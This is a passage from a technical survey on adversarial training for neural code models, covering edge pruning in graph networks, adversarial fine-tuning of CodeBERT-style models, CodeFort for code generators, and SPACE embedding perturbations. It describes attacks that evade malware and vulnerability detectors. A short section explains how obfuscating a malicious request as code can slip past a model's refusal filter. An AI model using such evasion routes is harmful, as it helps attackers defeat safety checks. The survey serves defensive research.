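The next step treats the graph as a network of pipes. Each relevant node is a source, with a supply of 100 times its score, and everything must flow to the node whose type the network is predicting. All edges of kind *q* have the same capacity *c_q*, and a standard solver chooses the capacities:

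$$\min \sum_q c_q \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le f_{st}\le c_{q(s,t)}$$

where *f_st* is the flow from node *s* to node *t*, and *q(s, t)* is the kind of that edge. At every node, the supply plus the incoming flow must equal the outgoing flow, except at the destination, which absorbs the total. The method keeps the kinds with a capacity above zero. Because all edges of a kind share one capacity, the solver tends to reuse kinds that it already needs elsewhere.

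In the paper's example, the network predicts a label for node 1 of a small tree. Node 1 has a relevance of 0.3 and node 6 has 0.7. Node 1's own information is already at node 1, so node 6 is the only source, with a supply of 70. The most efficient route from node 6 to node 1 goes through node 3. The letters in the table are the nodes' syntactic types.

| Edge | Kind | Flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
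| 6 → 3 | Node 6's type → B | 70 | Kept |
| 3 → 1 | B → A | 70 | Kept |
| 5 → 2 | B → A | 0 | Kept, since it is the same kind as 3 → 1 |
| 2 → 1 | A → A | 0 | Removed |

The edge from 5 to 2 is unnecessary but harmless, because node 2 no longer connects to node 1. Edits in the tree below node 2 therefore can't affect the prediction.

The call `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)` returns a number whatever its arguments contain. A refined graph for predicting this type can keep only the name `parseInt` and the number of arguments, so renaming `hex` to `color` does not change the graph. Some refined graphs are small enough that a program could check every valid renaming, which would replace an approximate search with a proof for those renamings.

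The flow calculation guarantees only that relevant nodes keep a path to the prediction. It assumes that the network can then still make the prediction, rather than measuring the loss directly. Gradients can also miss relevant nodes, so training has to continue on the smaller graphs.

### Training several models that can abstain

Removing edges works badly if the network must answer every question. Hard predictions draw on weak clues from all over a file, and keeping the loss the same for all of them would require most of the edges. Bielik and Vechev therefore let the network abstain during training. They add an "abstain" label and change the loss to

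$$L = -\log\,(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abstain}})$$

where *p_y* is the probability of the correct type. The weight *o* starts at the number of types, which encourages the network to answer, and then falls gradually towards 1, which makes abstaining more attractive when the network is unsure. After training, a confidence threshold determines which predictions the network makes.

The full method combines abstention, edge removal and adversarial training:

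1. Train a network normally, with the option to abstain.
2. Find the relevant nodes and remove the kinds of edges that the predictions don't need.
3. Continue with adversarial training on the smaller graphs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graphs stop shrinking.
5. Write the types that the network can predict into the programs, and train another network on the remaining predictions.

The last step makes later predictions easier. Once the first model has established that `parseInt` returns a number, the next model can infer the type of `v` in `v = parseInt(...)` from the assignment alone.

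Bielik and Vechev first required almost perfect accuracy on the predictions where the models did not abstain. A sequence of seven GNT models reached 99.93% accuracy and 99.98% robustness, and eight GGNN models reached 99.80% and 99.01%. These figures greatly overstate the models' performance, because the models abstained on about 70% of types and an abstention counts as robust. GNT correctly predicted 29.3% of types in unmodified code, and 90% of those predictions stayed correct under every rewrite tried. The corresponding figures for GGNN were 30.6% and 75.5%. GNT therefore still gave the right answer under attack for about 26% of all types, and GGNN for about 23%.

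A final model then predicted all the remaining types without abstaining, which makes the results comparable with those of ordinary adversarial training.

| Network | Measure | Normal training | Adversarial training alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGNN | Accuracy | 86.7 | 86.1 | 87.7 |
| GGNN | Robustness | 52.1 | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| GNT | Accuracy | 89.3 | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| GNT | Robustness | 47.4 | 50.0 | 62.3 |

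The full method raises each network's robustness by 14.9 points over normal training. Adversarial training alone raises it by 5.8 points for GGNN and 2.6 for GNT. The additional gain from the full method supports the view that long-range dependencies are a large part of the problem. But the full method also adds abstention and a sequence of models, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from that of removing edges. It also doesn't test the other steps without adversarial training, which may contribute more or less in combination than it does alone.

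### Was the search too weak?

Bielik and Vechev conclude that adversarial training alone is insufficient for code, but their experiment tested a weak form of it, with only 20 random modifications per prediction in each epoch. Many of those 20 may have changed nothing, because the share of places to edit is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.4, which gives a negative number about 40% of the time. If a negative share means no edits, only about 12 of the 20 attempts altered the program.

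Random search is particularly poor at finding harmful names for graph networks. In Yefet and colleagues' attacks, random search changed less than a tenth as many of a GGNN's correct answers as gradient-based search did. A GGNN trained against random names would therefore be trained on few of its worst cases. The comparison is imperfect because their network filled in blanked-out variables and read names letter by letter, but the gap is very large. Yefet and colleagues tested their defences only on code2vec, so they didn't measure how training against gradient-based search would affect a GGNN.

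Weak search is unlikely to be the only cause. Random tokens were enough to produce most of the gain in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' token-sequence model, although their method also picked the worst of eight transformations. The type-prediction test was also broader than theirs, since one attempt could edit many places across a file and use several kinds of rewrite. The type-prediction dataset was also smaller, with 1,000 files compared with their 150,000 methods. Training a GGNN on the same files, with gradients choosing the names, would show how much the search matters. Bielik and Vechev note that gradient-based search and edge removal could be combined.

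The choice of graph network can affect robustness more than adversarial training did here. Without any defence, GNN-FiLM was 26 points more robust than the GGNN under the gradient attack. Yefet and colleagues suggest that this is because GNN-FiLM's messages depend on the nodes at both ends of an edge, and perhaps because it relies more on program structure and less on names. A network that relies on structure could still be vulnerable to rewrites that change that structure.

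### Later results on malware and vulnerability detectors

Graph networks that give one yes-or-no answer per program have improved more. *Semantic-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (2020) describes retraining two malware detectors, a GCN and a related network called DGCNN, after adding 500 adversarial samples from each attack to the training data. One attack then evaded detection in 1% to 2% of cases, and another in 13% to 17%. Test accuracy stayed at about 95%. The detectors had trained on samples from the same attacks they faced in testing, so the results don't show how they would handle a new one.

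*Coca* (2024) uses random rewrites without searching for the worst-case one. It trains graph networks to give a function and its rewritten version similar vectors, and to give vulnerable and safe functions different ones. This raised F1 on unmodified C and C++ code for all three vulnerability detectors tested: from 32.0 to 35.9 for Devign, from 34.6 to 38.1 for ReVeal, and from 27.2 to 32.3 for DeepWuKong. The rewrites alone don't explain the gain, because with two other contrastive losses all three detectors scored below their normally trained versions. The results show that training on rewrites can help a graph network generalize, but they don't measure its resistance to attack.

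*NatGVD* reports the strongest recent result for a graph-based code model. Its attack changes the program graph without changing names, for example by swapping the branches of an `if` statement and negating the condition, or by splitting a long calculation into steps. It made three graph-based detectors miss between 33% and 53% of the vulnerable functions they had caught before the attack. LineVul, a CodeBERT-based detector that receives no graph, missed only 2%, although on a different dataset. Graph networks may therefore be easier to fool with structural rewrites than models that read plain tokens.

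Adversarial training reduced the evasion rate from 47.5% to 7.5% for ReGVD, a graph network that gets its initial node vectors from a pre-trained code model. The training set included variants of 360 functions. On the 40 other functions used for testing, the attack succeeded on 19 before adversarial training and 3 after. A drop this large is unlikely to be chance, but with so few test functions, the true evasion rate after training could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The 7.5% is also somewhat optimistic because it is the best result among several amounts of added data.

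*NatGVD*'s training method is closer to augmentation than to a search for the worst case. It generated 24,835 variants in advance and added 85% of them to the training set, which grew from 21,854 functions to 42,963. All the added functions were vulnerable. By the counts in *Coca*, about 46% of functions in the original dataset are vulnerable, so the additions would have raised the share to about 72%. A detector trained on this mixture may simply label more functions vulnerable, which would lower the evasion rate without improving its recognition of rewritten code. The false-positive rate after retraining would show whether this happened, but *NatGVD* compares false positives only for another defence, a majority vote among three detectors. The vote reduced evasion to 16.9% but produced 56% more false positives than ReGVD alone.

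## What happens when CodeBERT-style models are fine-tuned on adversarial programs?

Developers of CodeBERT-style models usually bring in adversarial programs at the very end of training, after they have fine-tuned the model for a task such as finding vulnerable functions. The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Attack the fine-tuned model on the programs in its own training set.
2. Add the resulting adversarial programs to the training set, each with the label of the original program.
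3. Train the model again on the enlarged set.

Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) describe adversarial fine-tuning as further training of the attacked model on the examples that the attack generated. A variant trains the model from scratch, as in the experiment that retrained an LSTM and ASTNN on programs from the renaming attack MHM. Papers that introduce an attack on code models often end with such a test to show that the attack is also useful for defence.

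### How the recipe departs from the min-max objective

Let *w₀* be the model's weights before the attack and *A* the attack. The recipe generates one adversarial program *zᵢ* for each training program *xᵢ*, and then minimizes an ordinary loss:

$$z_i = A(w_0, x_i, y_i), \qquad \min_{w} \sum_i \big[\,L(w,x_i,y_i) + L(w,z_i,y_i)\,\big]$$

In the min-max objective, the adversarial program depends on the current weights *w*, but here it depends only on *w₀*, so the second formula describes normal training on a dataset up to twice as large. Ramakrishnan and colleagues drew this distinction in 2020, when they called an earlier renaming defence "akin to dataset augmentation with adversarial examples" rather than robust optimization.

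The adversarial programs may not be the worst cases even for the old weights. The inner maximization requires the program with the highest loss, but most attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes, because an attacker needs nothing more. Suppose a vulnerability detector gives the correct answer a probability of 80%, and renaming a variable to `queue` lowers this to 48%. That flips the yes-or-no prediction, so the attack returns this program, which has a loss of 0.73. Another name might have lowered the probability to 5%, for a loss of 3.0, but the attack never tries it.

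Compute is the main reason to attack only once. ALERT, which renames variables to natural-looking names, tries about 30 names for each variable, so its greedy stage can run the model about 150 times on a function with five local variables. Training on that function once takes about as much compute as three of those runs. At that rate, if every attack tried all its candidates, attacking the whole training set once would take about as much compute as 50 epochs of normal fine-tuning. Many attacks succeed early and use less, but those that fail in the greedy stage go on to a genetic search, which takes more compute.

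A compromise would be to repeat the attack and fine-tuning for a few rounds, attacking the newly fine-tuned model each time. With enough rounds this approaches full adversarial training, and even a second round would expose weaknesses that the first round of fine-tuning left or created.

### The ALERT experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the method on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, fine-tuning each model for three tasks. The first is to detect vulnerabilities in C functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, with 21,854 functions for training. The second is to decide whether two Java methods do the same thing, with 90,102 training pairs. The third is to identify which of 70 programmers wrote a Python file from Google Code Jam, a programming contest, with only 528 training files. Before any attack, both models were about 64% accurate at detecting vulnerabilities, 97% at recognizing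 equivalent code and 90% at identifying authors.

They then ran ALERT on the training sets. They skipped programs that the model already got wrong and programs without a local variable to rename, and kept at most one adversarial program for each of the rest. When ALERT succeeded, they kept the first program that changed the prediction. When it failed, they kept the variant that gave the correct answer the lowest probability. This variant had the highest loss among those tried, so including variants from failed attacks brings the training a little closer to the inner maximization.

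The fine-tuned models were then tested on adversarial programs left over from the earlier attack experiments. Some of these programs came from ALERT, and others came from a version of MHM restricted to the same natural names. The original models had misclassified all of them. The table gives the percentage that the fine-tuned models classified correctly.

| Task | CodeBERT, MHM programs | CodeBERT, ALERT programs | GraphCodeBERT, MHM programs | GraphCodeBERT, ALERT programs |
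|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 80.5 | 88.1 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Recognizing equivalent code | 59.3 | 87.3 | 48.3 | 91.7 |
| Identifying the author | 63.9 | 87.4 | 98.7 | 96.2 |

Averaged over the three tasks, accuracy on the ALERT programs after fine-tuning is 87.6% for CodeBERT and 92.3% for GraphCodeBERT. Yang and colleagues present these averages as increases in robustness of 87.59% and 92.32% over the original models' score of zero. That score is zero by construction, because the test included only programs that had fooled the original models. On the full set of programs that ALERT attacked, CodeBERT already kept its correct answer in 46% to 72% of cases without any defence, depending on the task.

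The MHM columns are a better indication of what the models learned. MHM chose from the same pool of names as ALERT and differed only in how it searched. In the equivalence task, GraphCodeBERT classified 91.7% of ALERT's programs correctly but only 48.3% of MHM's, which is about chance for a yes-or-no question. From fine-tuning, this model seems to have learned to handle ALERT's choices more than renaming in general. However, the MHM figure comes from few programs, because MHM had fooled GraphCodeBERT on no more than about 130 of the 4,000 test pairs. The authorship figures are also rough, because the test set has only 132 files, but in that task GraphCodeBERT did slightly better on MHM's programs than on ALERT's.

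### Why a stored attack is an easier test

Yang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on adversarial programs found by searching against the old weights, so the test measures whether old attacks still work. They did not attack the fine-tuned models again, and an attacker can search for new rewrites that fool them.

In this made-up example, a model passes one test and fails the other. A vulnerability detector checks a function with a variable called `buffer`. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for four possible names for that variable.

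| Variable name | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| `buffer` (original) | 80% | 85% |
| `queue` | 40% | 75% |
| `cache` | 55% | 60% |
| `block` | 60% | 45% |

Suppose an attack on the model before fine-tuning causes a misclassification by renaming an identifier to `queue`, and the renamed program goes into a fixed test set. The fine-tuned model classifies that program correctly, so the function counts as robust on this test set. But a new attack on the fine-tuned model would succeed by renaming the identifier to `block`.

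The gap between the two tests can be very wide, because the stored test checks one rewrite per program and a fresh attack checks many. Suppose each of 30 candidate names has a 12% chance of fooling the fine-tuned model, independently of the others. A stored test with one name per program would show 88% accuracy, about the same as CodeBERT's in the ALERT experiment. A fresh attack trying all 30 names would succeed on 1 − 0.88³⁰, or 98%, of programs. The effects of real names are not independent, since a model that is not fooled by one new name for a variable will probably not be fooled by many others, so the true success rate should be well below 98%. But 88% accuracy on stored programs is compatible with almost any fresh-attack success rate above a certain minimum.

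ALERT originally changed 53.6% of CodeBERT's correct predictions in vulnerability detection, and the fine-tuned model still gets 11.9% of the stored programs that caused those changes wrong. If no new rewrite could fool the fine-tuned model, the attack's success rate would have fallen to about 6%. The same calculation for GraphCodeBERT gives a fall from 77% to about 8%. Both estimates are minimums, because fine-tuning may have left other weaknesses or created new ones.

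In the MHM experiment, researchers attacked their retrained classifiers again, and MHM still succeeded about half the time. They had enlarged the training set by only 5%, whereas Yang and colleagues added up to one adversarial program for every original, so CodeBERT may have gained more. The MHM result is still a reason to expect a fresh attack to succeed much more often than 6% or 8% of the time.

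Some stored programs might also stop fooling the model without any adversarial training. The attack stops at the first renaming that changes the prediction, so many stored programs are close to the boundary between two answers, and a small change in the weights can move them back across it. Fine-tuning for longer on the original data would also change the weights. Yang and colleagues did not compare against a model trained this way, so it is unclear how much of the 88% comes from the adversarial programs.

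They also do not report the fine-tuned models' accuracy on unmodified code, which matters especially for the two yes-or-no tasks. If ALERT mostly caused the detector to label vulnerable functions as safe, a model that had merely become more likely to predict "vulnerable" would score well on the stored programs but raise more false alarms on unmodified ones.

### Later attacks and stronger searches

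*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) combines an attack, a robustness measure and a defence in one framework, CARROT. The attack uses hill climbing, repeatedly making the small change to the program that most improves the attack. The paper covers both older networks, such as LSTMs and ASTNN, and pre-trained ones such as CodeBERT. CARROT's robustness measure approximates a model's worst-case performance over the permitted changes. After a model is retrained, such a measure is informative only if the search runs against the new weights.

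*Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code* (2023), which also combines a new attack with a defence, goes further on theory. Its main contribution to defence is a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against program transformations, from which it derives a fairly simple training method. Its attack was significantly more effective than existing attacks on both defended and undefended models. Testing on defended models is more demanding because the attacker can respond to the defence.

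Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, likewise attacked three models that already had defences. Earlier renaming attacks were limited by the small supply of substitute names and the computation needed to check each one against the model. To address both limits, their method represents names as vectors and looks for promising substitutes near one another. They report that it works efficiently on the defended models too.

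Huang, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models*, observe that attacks such as ALERT make little use of failed attempts. Their attack, ITGen, encodes each variant of a program as a string of bits and uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, including failures, to predict which combination of names is worth testing next. Over nine models, ITGen's success rate was on average 48% higher than ALERT's and 70% higher than that of BeamAttack, another recent method.

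Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ITGen's adversarial programs and report that the models became more robust. ITGen's stronger search should help, since Srikant and colleagues found that training a token-sequence model against a better attack also protected it against weaker ones. The stronger search also gives further reason to doubt the older results. If ALERT misses many of the renamings that fool a model, then resisting ALERT's programs, let alone a stored set of them, is weak evidence that the model will resist every natural renaming.

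A few researchers have changed the training procedure instead of the attack. In *Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues use mutual learning, in which networks train together and learn from each other's predictions as well as from the labels. Their models' accuracy stayed within 2.43% of the originals'. In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, Wen, Hu and colleagues provide a benchmark for renaming attacks and use the generated tests for fine-tuning.

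The one-shot recipe also remains in use for newer classification problems. In *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025), the classifier predicts whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of code, and the attack replaces loops and branches with equivalent ones. The attack chooses rewrites for each program based on how often different styles occur in human-written and machine-written training code, rather than uniformly at random. This makes sense for a detector that relies on style, but the style counts come from the data and not from the detector's current weights.

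### Why code generators need a different objective

CodeBERT was already an old model by 2025, and classification is no longer the main use of neural networks for code. Large generative models write whole functions from a description or continue a program given its beginning. Yang and colleagues excluded these models from their 2022 experiments because they process code only from left to right and cannot use what comes after the current token.

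In *CodeFort* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services studied code generation models. They argue that the earlier methods do not carry over directly, partly because the correct answer can change. Renaming a variable in a vulnerable function leaves it vulnerable. But if a prompt contains the first half of a function and its loop variable changes from `i` to `b`, the model must use `b` in the second half because `i` no longer exists.

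They divide rewrites into two kinds accordingly. A rewrite is context-free if the original completion still works after it, as when someone replaces a word in a comment with a synonym. It is context-sensitive if the completion has to change in step with the prompt, as with the renamed loop variable. Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the correct completion and *T* the rewrite, and let Cor mean that the completed function passes its tests. A context-sensitive rewrite satisfies

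$$\mathrm{Cor}\big(T(x)+T(c)\big) \quad\text{and not}\quad \mathrm{Cor}\big(T(x)+c\big)$$

where the plus sign joins the prompt and the completion. A min-max objective for a generator would therefore have to rewrite both parts together:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\max_{T} L\big(w,T(x),T(c)\big)\Big]$$

This can still be computed for renaming, since the same tool can rename the variable everywhere. The harder problem is that the loss compares the model's output with one reference completion, while a programming task usually has many correct solutions. A rewrite might make a `while` loop more likely than the `for` loop in the reference. The loss would then rise and the rewrite would be scored as damaging, even if the new function passed every test. Running the code generated for each candidate would avoid this mistake but make each step of the search much slower.

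Fine-tuning a generator on adversarial programs also teaches it to write their flaws. A generator learns to predict each token of a program from the tokens before it, so if the training set contains functions with useless `if (false)` blocks or typos in the comments, the model learns to produce them. A classifier doesn't have this problem because it uses the program only as input and learns to predict a separate label.

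### Masking and consistency losses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues solve the last problem by leaving certain tokens out of the loss. Their program compares each original function with its rewritten version and marks every token as unchanged, altered by a context-free rewrite, or altered by a context-sensitive one. The training loss then skips the context-free alterations:

$$L(x,m) = -\sum_{i:\, m_i \neq F} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

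Here *mᵢ* is the mark on token *i*, and *F* stands for context-free. The skipped tokens remain in the input, so the model is still trained to predict sensible code after a useless block, but not to predict the block itself. A renamed variable stays in the loss because the model should learn to repeat the new name.

They combine this masking with two ways of adding rewritten programs. Data augmentation replaces some programs in each batch with rewritten versions. Batch augmentation keeps all the originals and adds the rewritten versions, which uses more computation per batch.

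A consistency loss also penalizes the model for making different predictions on the two versions of a program. Zhang, Wang and colleagues adapt one such loss, adversarial logits pairing, from image classification. The comparison is simple for an image classifier, which makes one prediction per image, but a generator makes a prediction at every token, and the two versions may have different lengths. In one of their schematic examples, the letters A C D E F G H C I become A B X D E F Y X Z Z. The method compares the model's predictions only for the unchanged letters A, D, E and F, matching them even though D, E and F have moved one place to the right.

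Despite its name, adversarial logits pairing in CodeFort uses random rewrites and does not search for the one with the highest loss. For each program, CodeFort's tools pick several types of rewrite at random, then a random instance of each. The types come from ReCode, a benchmark that tests code generation models on altered comments, function names, formatting and syntax. The stated design goal was high-throughput training, and random pairs suit it because developers can generate them in advance and reuse them as the model's weights change.

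The training raised the average robust pass rate of CodeGen, a family of open code generators, from 14.79% to 21.74%. The robust pass rate is the share of programming problems that the models still solve after a rewrite of the prompt. It improved most for syntax changes such as renamed variables, which had been the most damaging. Before training, these changes lowered the models' original pass rate by 95%, and after training they lowered it by 55%. A model that solves 20% of the unmodified problems would solve 1% after a 95% drop and 9% after a 55% drop.

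These are substantial gains without a search, but syntax changes still cut the pass rate by more than half. Batch augmentation with masking and consistency losses did better than data augmentation. A contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors for two versions of the same program, had helped CodeBERT-style models but had a negligible effect on the generators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had expected it to help. It probably had little effect because it compares one vector per program, while a generator needs to distinguish between individual tokens.

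It is not yet known whether a worst-case search would improve on these results. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments with smaller networks, picking the worst of eight transformations gave large gains over plain augmentation, even with random names. The same method would be feasible for a generator, since it needs only a few forward passes per program and no gradient attack.

### Larger models and malicious requests

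Evidence from 2025 does not support the idea that larger models are naturally robust to rewrites, at least for models of moderate size, so the effect of fine-tuning on adversarial programs still matters. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite programs, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops or adding print statements, and tested whether models still recognized the author. To check that the rewrites preserved behaviour, the researchers submitted every program to LeetCode, a website that runs solutions to programming exercises against tests. They also discarded rewrites in which GPT-4 changed more than requested. 35,498 programs passed all the checks.

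CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and two related models, each with 125 million parameters, were harder to fool than UniXcoder, with 223 million, and DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion. A model ten times larger therefore isn't necessarily more robust, but the comparison doesn't show that size causes fragility, because the models also differ in design and training data. Even the largest of them is tiny compared with the leading models of 2026.

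For large generative models, robustness to rewrites also matters for preventing misuse. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes how a filter may reject a malicious request in plain language but accept the same request written as obfuscated code. The proposed defence is to obfuscate malicious code automatically and add it to the training data, so that the model learns to recognize what the code does in any form. This is again data augmentation, because no attack adapts to the model during training.

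Worst-case training would fit the task of refusing malicious requests better than it fits code completion. A malicious request should be refused however the attacker renames variables or rearranges loops, so the label stays fixed and the original min-max objective applies unchanged. Worst-case training is also meant for situations like this one, where a real attacker can try many disguises. The search for worst-case transformations would need an added safeguard so that the model does not learn to refuse ordinary code that only looks obfuscated.

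Outside researchers can do little adversarial training on the most widely used models because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the parameters of hosted systems such as GitHub Copilot are inaccessible. They can attack such a system through its outputs and publish the programs that fool it, but only the developer can run the attack during training.

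## Can training perturb embeddings instead of rewriting programs?

Names and statements are discrete, but the network computes with embeddings, whose values can vary continuously. Training can therefore leave the program unchanged and add a small vector to its embeddings, using the gradient to find the vector that raises the loss most.

This approach came to code from natural language. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) used it to make language models more accurate on ordinary text and did not focus on its security benefits. The method raised the average score of BERT, a widely used language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on a set of language-understanding tasks. In 2022, Li and colleagues adapted the approach to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT as SPACE (Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Embeddings).

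### The objective and the search

Let φ(*x*) be the table of embeddings for program *x*, with one row per token, and let δ be a table of the same shape to add to it. The objective becomes

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le \epsilon} L(w,\phi(x)+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The norm ‖δ‖ with subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of δ, so ε limits the total size of the change. The perturbation set is now a ball around the original embeddings instead of a list of programs. Gradient ascent searches it in steps of fixed length η:

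$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t+\eta\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_F}\right),\qquad g_t=\nabla_{\delta}L(w,\phi(x)+\delta_t,y)$$

The projection Π shrinks δ back to size ε if a step takes it outside the ball.

A search with *K* steps needs *K* forward and backward runs, but standard adversarial training uses only the final perturbation to update the weights. Each backward run can also produce the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. Two earlier methods, FreeAT and YOPO, used this to speed up adversarial training, and Zhu and colleagues built on them with FreeLB. FreeLB averages the weight gradients over all *K* steps and updates the weights once, so the network learns from *K* perturbed versions of each input.

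### How SPACE perturbs names

Li and colleagues add two restrictions for code. SPACE perturbs only identifiers, the names of variables, functions and classes, and leaves keywords and operators unchanged. It also uses the same perturbation wherever an identifier occurs, just as a renaming has to change every occurrence. For each batch of programs, SPACE takes these steps:

1. It sets the perturbation of every identifier to zero.
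2. It adds the perturbations to the embeddings and runs the network forward and backward.
3. It adds 1/*K* of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. It moves each identifier's perturbation by a length η in the direction that raises the loss, and projects it if necessary.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 *K* times, it updates the weights with the total.

Take the Python function `def total(price, tax): return price + tax * price`. The variable `price` occurs three times and `tax` twice. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the gradients at the three occurrences of `price` are (0.2, −0.1), (0.3, −0.5) and (0.1, −0.2). The gradient for their shared perturbation is the sum, (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. With η = 0.05, the first step gives `price` a perturbation of (0.03, −0.04). If the gradients for `tax` add up to (0, 0.5), its perturbation is (0, 0.05). The network then receives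 these embeddings for the returned expression:

| Token | Original embedding | Perturbation | Perturbed embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price` | (1.0, 0.4) | (0.03, −0.04) | (1.03, 0.36) |
| `+` | (0.2, 0.1) | none | (0.2, 0.1) |
| `tax` | (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 0.05) | (0.50, 0.95) |
| `*` | (0.3, 0.7) | none | (0.3, 0.7) |
| `price` | (1.0, 0.4) | (0.03, −0.04) | (1.03, 0.36) |

A second step in the same direction would take the perturbation of `price` to (0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.10. If ε is 0.08, the projection scales it back to (0.048, −0.064). The function name `total` would get its own perturbation. If the three occurrences of `price` did not share a perturbation, they would move in different directions, as if they were different variables.

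CodeBERT splits longer names into several tokens, and SPACE keeps one perturbation vector for each token in a name. In a function with parameters `string_a` and `string_b`, the token `string` can therefore have a different perturbation in each name.

Li and colleagues used three steps, each with one run of the network. The perturbations start at zero, so the first run is on the original program, and a third of each weight update comes from unmodified code. The perturbation computed in the last run is never fed to the network.

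### Results on defect detection

Li and colleagues call their defect-detection dataset Defects4J, the name of a well-known collection of Java bugs, but they cite the Devign paper and describe labelled C functions. The dataset is also the same size as the Devign data from the ALERT experiments. The results are therefore about finding vulnerabilities in C.

They trained GraphCodeBERT in six ways, then attacked each version with MHM and ALERT, which both rename variables. The table gives each version's accuracy on unmodified functions and the attack success rates, in percent.

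| Training | Accuracy | MHM success | ALERT success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64.06 | 55.17 | 76.95 |
| With real transformed programs | 63.47 | 56.24 | 75.91 |
| Random perturbation of all tokens | 64.41 | 54.89 | 74.75 |
| Gradient-based perturbation of all tokens | 64.45 | 52.36 | 73.53 |
| Random perturbation of identifiers | 65.08 | 50.27 | 69.54 |
| SPACE | 66.12 | 44.32 | 65.89 |

SPACE lowers the success rate of both attacks by about 11 points and also raises accuracy by 2 points. These are encouraging results for a method that only needs about three times the compute of normal training, but the model is still easy to fool. Its robust accuracy under ALERT is

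$$64.06\% \times (1-0.7695) \approx 15\%$$

after normal training, and

$$66.12\% \times (1-0.6589) \approx 23\%$$

after SPACE. Under MHM, it rises from about 29% to 37%. About 54% of the functions in this dataset are not vulnerable, so a useless detector that labelled every function safe would score 54% with or without an attack.

The success rates for the normally trained model under MHM and ALERT match those in the original ALERT experiments to two decimal places. Li and colleagues may have reused those figures. If so, the first row describes a slightly different model, and "MHM" probably means the version restricted to natural names. Reuse is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because three of the other training methods in the table gave rates within 4 points of the first row under both attacks.

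SPACE raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 62.08% to 66.01%. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, since a normally trained CodeBERT reached about 64% in the ALERT experiments.

### Which parts of the method matter

Restricting the perturbation to identifiers seems to matter at least as much as using the gradient. Against ALERT, randomly perturbing identifiers accounts for 7.4 points of the 11.1-point improvement, and using the gradient to choose the direction adds the other 3.7. Against MHM, random perturbation accounts for 4.9 points and the gradient adds 6.0. Gradient-based perturbation of all tokens does worse than random perturbation of identifiers in every column.

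Li and colleagues argue that small changes to keywords could alter what a program does and so make its label wrong. Their argument is only an analogy, since a slightly shifted embedding of `while` is not the embedding of any other keyword. A simpler explanation is that MHM and ALERT change only names, so training that concentrates on names prepares the model better for them. The ranking could also be partly due to chance, because each result comes from a single training run.

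Data augmentation with real transformed programs barely helped against either attack and slightly lowered accuracy. Augmentation also did little for code2seq. The results show that SPACE beats random rewriting at the same number of training examples. But Li and colleagues do not compare SPACE with worst-case training on real rewrites, so their results don't show that perturbing embeddings is better than adversarial training on programs.

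### Code search and question answering

In code search, the model receives an English description and ranks the functions in a database. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the correct function, averaged over all queries. If the correct function comes first for one query and fourth for another, the score is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 62.5 on a scale of 100.

MHM and ALERT need class probabilities, which a search model does not produce, so Li and colleagues built a fixed test set using the three transformations that Ramakrishnan and colleagues had found most effective. The scores are averages over six programming languages.

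| Model and training | Unmodified code | Transformed code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, normal | 69.3 | 63.8 |
| CodeBERT, all tokens perturbed | 69.5 | 64.7 |
| CodeBERT, SPACE | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT, normal | 71.3 | 64.7 |
| GraphCodeBERT, all tokens perturbed | 71.5 | 67.1 |
| GraphCodeBERT, SPACE | 72.4 | 70.3 |

SPACE removes about two thirds of the drop for both models. In a separate Python test that replaces every function argument with a generic name such as `arg_0`, SPACE raises CodeBERT's score from 27.2 to 32.6 and GraphCodeBERT's from 35.2 to 41.3.

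The gains were smaller for answering questions about code. GraphCodeBERT's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, rose from 32.4 to 34.9 on transformed Python programs and from 30.1 to 32.9 on transformed Java programs.

As with the stored programs in the ALERT experiment, these fixed test sets are an easier test than a fresh attack on each model.

### The gap between small perturbations and real names

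The main objection to perturbing embeddings during training is that the perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any program. The embeddings of real names are isolated points, and a perturbed vector almost always falls between them. Training may therefore cover inputs that no attacker can produce and miss the ones an attacker would use.

Zhu and colleagues describe their adversary as strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can make changes that are impossible in text. This is true only if the ball of embedding perturbations used in training also contains the edits that are possible in text. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *SemRoDe* that attacks on text often replace words with others that lie outside this ball.

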